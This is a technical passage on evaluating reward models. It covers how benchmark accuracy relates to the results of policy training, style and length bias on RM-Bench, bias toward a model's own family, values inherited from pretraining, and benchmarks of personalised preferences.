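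With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and none of the harm-aware correlations does. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have found the best one for both Llama policies, while choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26 and 18 percent of the possible gain. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for ordinary accuracy.

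The RewardBench 2 column uses that benchmark's prompts and responses, excluding the Ties domain, with ArmoRM's preferences as the labels. The figures in this column are lower for every policy, which supports testing reward models on the prompts the policy will train on. Shang and colleagues report similar trends with another dataset, another reward model as the true reward, and a GPT model as the judge of the trained policies.

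The 1.8B version of InternLM2-Reward shows that both measures can miss large differences in training results. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 reward models, but it made the 1B Llama policy so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained version to the original in fewer than 1 percent of comparisons. Its ordinary accuracy was 83 percent and its harm-aware accuracy was 85 percent in both cases.

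## Probes of what else the score responds to

Two reward models with the same accuracy can depend on different features of a response. Researchers can test which features matter by holding quality fixed, changing one feature, such as length, and checking whether the score changes. The rewording tests on RewardBench worked this way. When researchers can't hold quality fixed, they give several reward models the same responses and compare the rankings. If Llama-based models rank a response higher than Gemma-based models do, the response's quality can't explain the difference, because all the models scored the same text.

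### Style and length

RM-Bench includes short, long and formatted versions of every right and wrong answer, so Liu, Yao and colleagues could sort its comparisons by style. Both answers have the same style in the normal condition. The right answer is longer or has more formatting in the easy condition, and the reverse is true in the hard condition. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same in all three. One that rewarded only length and formatting would score 100 in the easy condition, about 50 in the normal one and 0 in the hard one.

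| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B v0.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX 8B | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Of the 20 models with the highest averages in 2024, 13 scored below 50 in the hard condition, meaning they preferred the better-presented wrong answer more than half the time. The 20 models' scores were within 10 points of each other in the normal condition but spanned 36 points in the hard one. A test that always presented both answers in the same style would have missed most of this difference.

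Presentation affects the scores of Skywork's model roughly as much as correctness does. When the styles match, the log odds that the model scores the right answer higher are about 1.1. Better presentation of the right answer adds about 1.0, and worse presentation subtracts about 1.2. Presentation counts for more relative to correctness where errors are hard to spot. In the hard condition, the same model scored only 28.4 in mathematics and 30.7 in code.

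The Schrödinger's cat example shows the effect of length alone. URM's 8B model scored the wrong answer only 0.01 points lower for its factual error, but adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised that answer's score by 0.19.

A bias toward long answers is common but not universal. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, did better when the right answer was plainer than the wrong one. Length also affects more than style, since RM-Bench's short chat answers average 40 tokens and its long ones over 350. A user may reasonably want the extra detail, but not in a wrong answer.

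One way to reduce the bias is to change the training data. OffsetBias was trained on preference data meant to counter such biases. Compared with FsfairX, another 8B model built on Llama 3, it scored 7 points higher in the hard condition, 1 point higher in the normal one and 2 points lower in the easy one. A weaker response to style would produce this pattern. But different teams trained the two models, so the 7 points may not all come from the debiased data.

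Another approach is to rate qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron-4 340B does. Its gap between the easy and hard conditions was 25 points, compared with 42 for Skywork's model. But when Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its correctness ratings against its verbosity ratings, right and wrong answers separated clearly only in the safety domain. They overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, and a separate verbosity rating can't help much if the correctness rating doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

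**What a high score rules out.** A model can score high on RewardBench despite style bias, as Skywork's 8B v0.1 model did with 92.5. A high enough RM-Bench average rules out the most severe style bias, because each of the three conditions supplies a third of the comparisons. Even with perfect scores in the other two conditions, a model needs more than 50 in the hard one to average above 83.3. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 92.8, so its hard score must be at least 78. The 8B Qwen version averages 82.6, so its hard score could be as low as about 48.

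A reward model's style bias also seems to carry over to the policies trained with it. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four PPO policies, each trained with a reward model that had learned from a different dataset of 60,000 pairs. When a chat benchmark corrected for length and formatting, a policy's score fell less if its reward model had done better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. The trend is plausible, but four policies are too few to estimate it reliably.

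### Text from the same model family

Malik and colleagues compared reward models and found that they lean toward their own base model's writing, which might help explain the poor PPO results with Llama-based reward models. For each reward model, they converted the scores of the eight language models' answers into ranks within each prompt. Some of the eight surely wrote better answers than others, but differences in quality affect every reward model's ranking. They therefore looked for a further difference, such as Tulu's answers ranking higher with Tulu-based reward models than with Llama-based or Qwen-based ones.

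Malik and colleagues found this lean toward the base model's family in all three families and describe it as slight but statistically significant. Training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu mix, which includes responses written by Tulu, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mix did. The lean toward the base model's family remained when they analyzed each data source separately.

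Benchmark accuracy can easily miss a reward model's preference for one model family's writing. In RewardBench 2's instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so any bonus for that model's family applies to all four and cancels out. Other domains mix responses from many models, which keeps the benchmark from consistently favouring one family but doesn't measure the reward model's preference.

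The bonus should also mostly cancel in best-of-n sampling, since one policy generates every candidate. It matters more to a developer who filters a dataset of responses from several models, because the reward model may keep too many from its own family.

### One-word answers and inherited values

Reward models also differ on questions with no right answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading reward models to score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma 2 models, so it found the true highest and lowest scores among one-token answers.

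The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The Llama-based model, for example, scored "homosexuals" very low. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If so, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the group.

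Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative each word is, this held for five of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest thing" and for eight when it asked for the worst. Frequency has nothing to do with whether a word is a good answer, so this looks like an effect of the language model's original training to predict text.

The first study gives only weak evidence that the base model causes the differences in values. A shared base model alone explains about 27 percent of the variation in how similarly the reward models rank tokens. But when Christian and colleagues also included developer, size and RewardBench rank, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the explained variation. These factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three largest models all used Gemma 2 27B and held three of the top five RewardBench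 ranks.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by largely the same team, has a stronger design, with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing, and a word list that psychologists have validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

For the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the four Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

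The team also tested five moral categories, with less consistent results. Words about care followed the same pattern, ranking higher with Gemma when the question asked for the best thing and lower when it asked for the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions. These differences may partly reflect a tendency to score those words highly in any context, rather than a preference for what they describe.

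**Tracing the difference to the base model.** The language models behind the reward models show the same split. Llama 3.2 3B gives relatively more probability to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This holds for both the instruction-tuned versions and the original versions, which were trained only to predict text.

To search the whole vocabulary for differences, the team used a score based on the same log ratio as DPO. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

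$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps very unlikely tokens from dominating. If Gemma would answer "Love" 60 percent of the time and Llama 20 percent, the score is $0.4 \times \log(1/3) = -0.44$. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio but a score close to zero.

For the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score in the vocabulary and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team compared seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap generally grew with model size.

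**How much of the gap training removes.** The team also trained its own Bradley-Terry reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical data and settings. With the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork mix, the gap in values shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small only at about 100,000 pairs. Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more toward communion than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama persisted at 106,000 pairs, the most tested.

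These runs may overstate how long the difference lasts in practice. The team used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while most developers update all the weights. Nobody has run the test on a model trained on millions of pairs, such as Skywork-Reward-V2. The evidence comes from very short answers, which reward models rarely see in training, though Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer sequences.

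All ten public models in these studies ranked among the top 40 on RewardBench, so a high score doesn't rule out inherited values. RewardBench covers factual errors, broken code and unsafe replies, and has no items that would reveal those values. A developer who switches from a Llama-based to a Gemma-based reward model for a better score may also change which values the policy learns to express.

### Whose preferences the score follows

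A standard reward model's input doesn't identify the user. Suppose two people send the same prompt asking how to prepare for a job interview, but one wants a checklist and the other wants a detailed discussion. The reward model must rank the same response first for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

A benchmark with a single right answer can't reveal disagreement between people, because it records only one of the two preferences, or the majority's. A reward model can score 100 percent by always matching that label. Higher accuracy means a closer fit to the benchmark's standard, just as training on labels pooled from different people fits the model to a single combined judge.

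**Preferences stated in the prompt.** For RMGAP, Zhou and Li started with 1,097 tasks and had language models write four responses to each that differ clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts for each task, one suited to each response. For the task of defining armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits the short, formal response, and a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers suits the long, casual one.

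This design tests whether a reward model adapts its ranking to the prompt. A model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would put the right one first exactly 25 percent of the time. It would also get exactly half the pairs right, because each pair appears once in each direction. A general tendency to score long answers higher therefore wouldn't raise a model's results above chance.

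| Scalar reward model | Accuracy on RMGAP pairs |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B (Qwen) | 70.0 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Llama) | 68.0 |
| URM 8B | 67.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 64.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 62.7 |

All five models adapt to the prompt to some extent, but the best puts the right response first only 49 percent of the time. The Llama version of Skywork-V2 scores more than 5 points higher than the Qwen version on RewardBench 2 but 2 points lower on this test. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, also reached 49 percent when it ranked all four responses together.

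Zhou and Li worded every prompt three ways to test whether the ranking changed. The best scalar model gave the same full ranking for all three wordings 58 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for Qwen3-235B. Consistency is good only if the model is also accurate, since a model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained with DPO were about as consistent as the best scalar model, but they got only about 55 percent of pairs right.

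Each RMGAP prompt describes the wanted style, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model follows stated preferences. It doesn't cover cases like that of the two job-seekers, whose prompts are identical. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so results could differ on real users' requests.

**Preferences left unstated.** *Personalized RewardBench* comes closer to the job-seekers' situation. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. The reward model receives the question and the answers but not the list. The table gives average accuracy across three subject areas. It also gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a small policy's answers met the users' needs after best-of-16 selection or PPO with each reward model.

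| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (original policy)* | | *0.14* | *0.14* |
| Skywork-V2 1B (Llama) | 66.9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-V2 3B (Llama) | 66.8 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Llama) | 68.5 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Models that improve on general benchmarks improve little on this test. The 8B Skywork model scores 9 points higher than the 3B one on RewardBench 2 but less than 2 points higher here.

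Even the accuracy above 50 percent isn't evidence of personalisation, because these models had no information about the user beyond the question. Some of the wanted points would appeal to most people, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work. Human raters also gave the chosen answers higher marks for general helpfulness, about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the rejected ones. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of common function words picked out the chosen answers with up to 65 percent accuracy.

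The benchmark predicts policy quality better than two earlier personalised tests, but only weakly. Its rank correlation is 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. With six reward models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. InternLM2 1.8B is the clearest exception, with the lowest accuracy but nearly the best policies. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which may explain why two policies were worse than the original.

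Pasting ten of a user's past questions into the reward models' input lowered their accuracy, probably because they had never trained on such text. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely preferences. Training with a user profile produced gains of 1 to 3 points for a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3.1 8B, but losses of 1 to 3 points for one based on Llama 3.2 3B.

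Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 75 percent without user information and more than 98 percent when it saw the list of wanted points. Some of that gain is expected because Gemini had written the answers from the same lists. But it also shows that working out what a particular user wants is most of what makes the task difficult. A score based only on the prompt and response can't reflect differences between two users who ask the same question.
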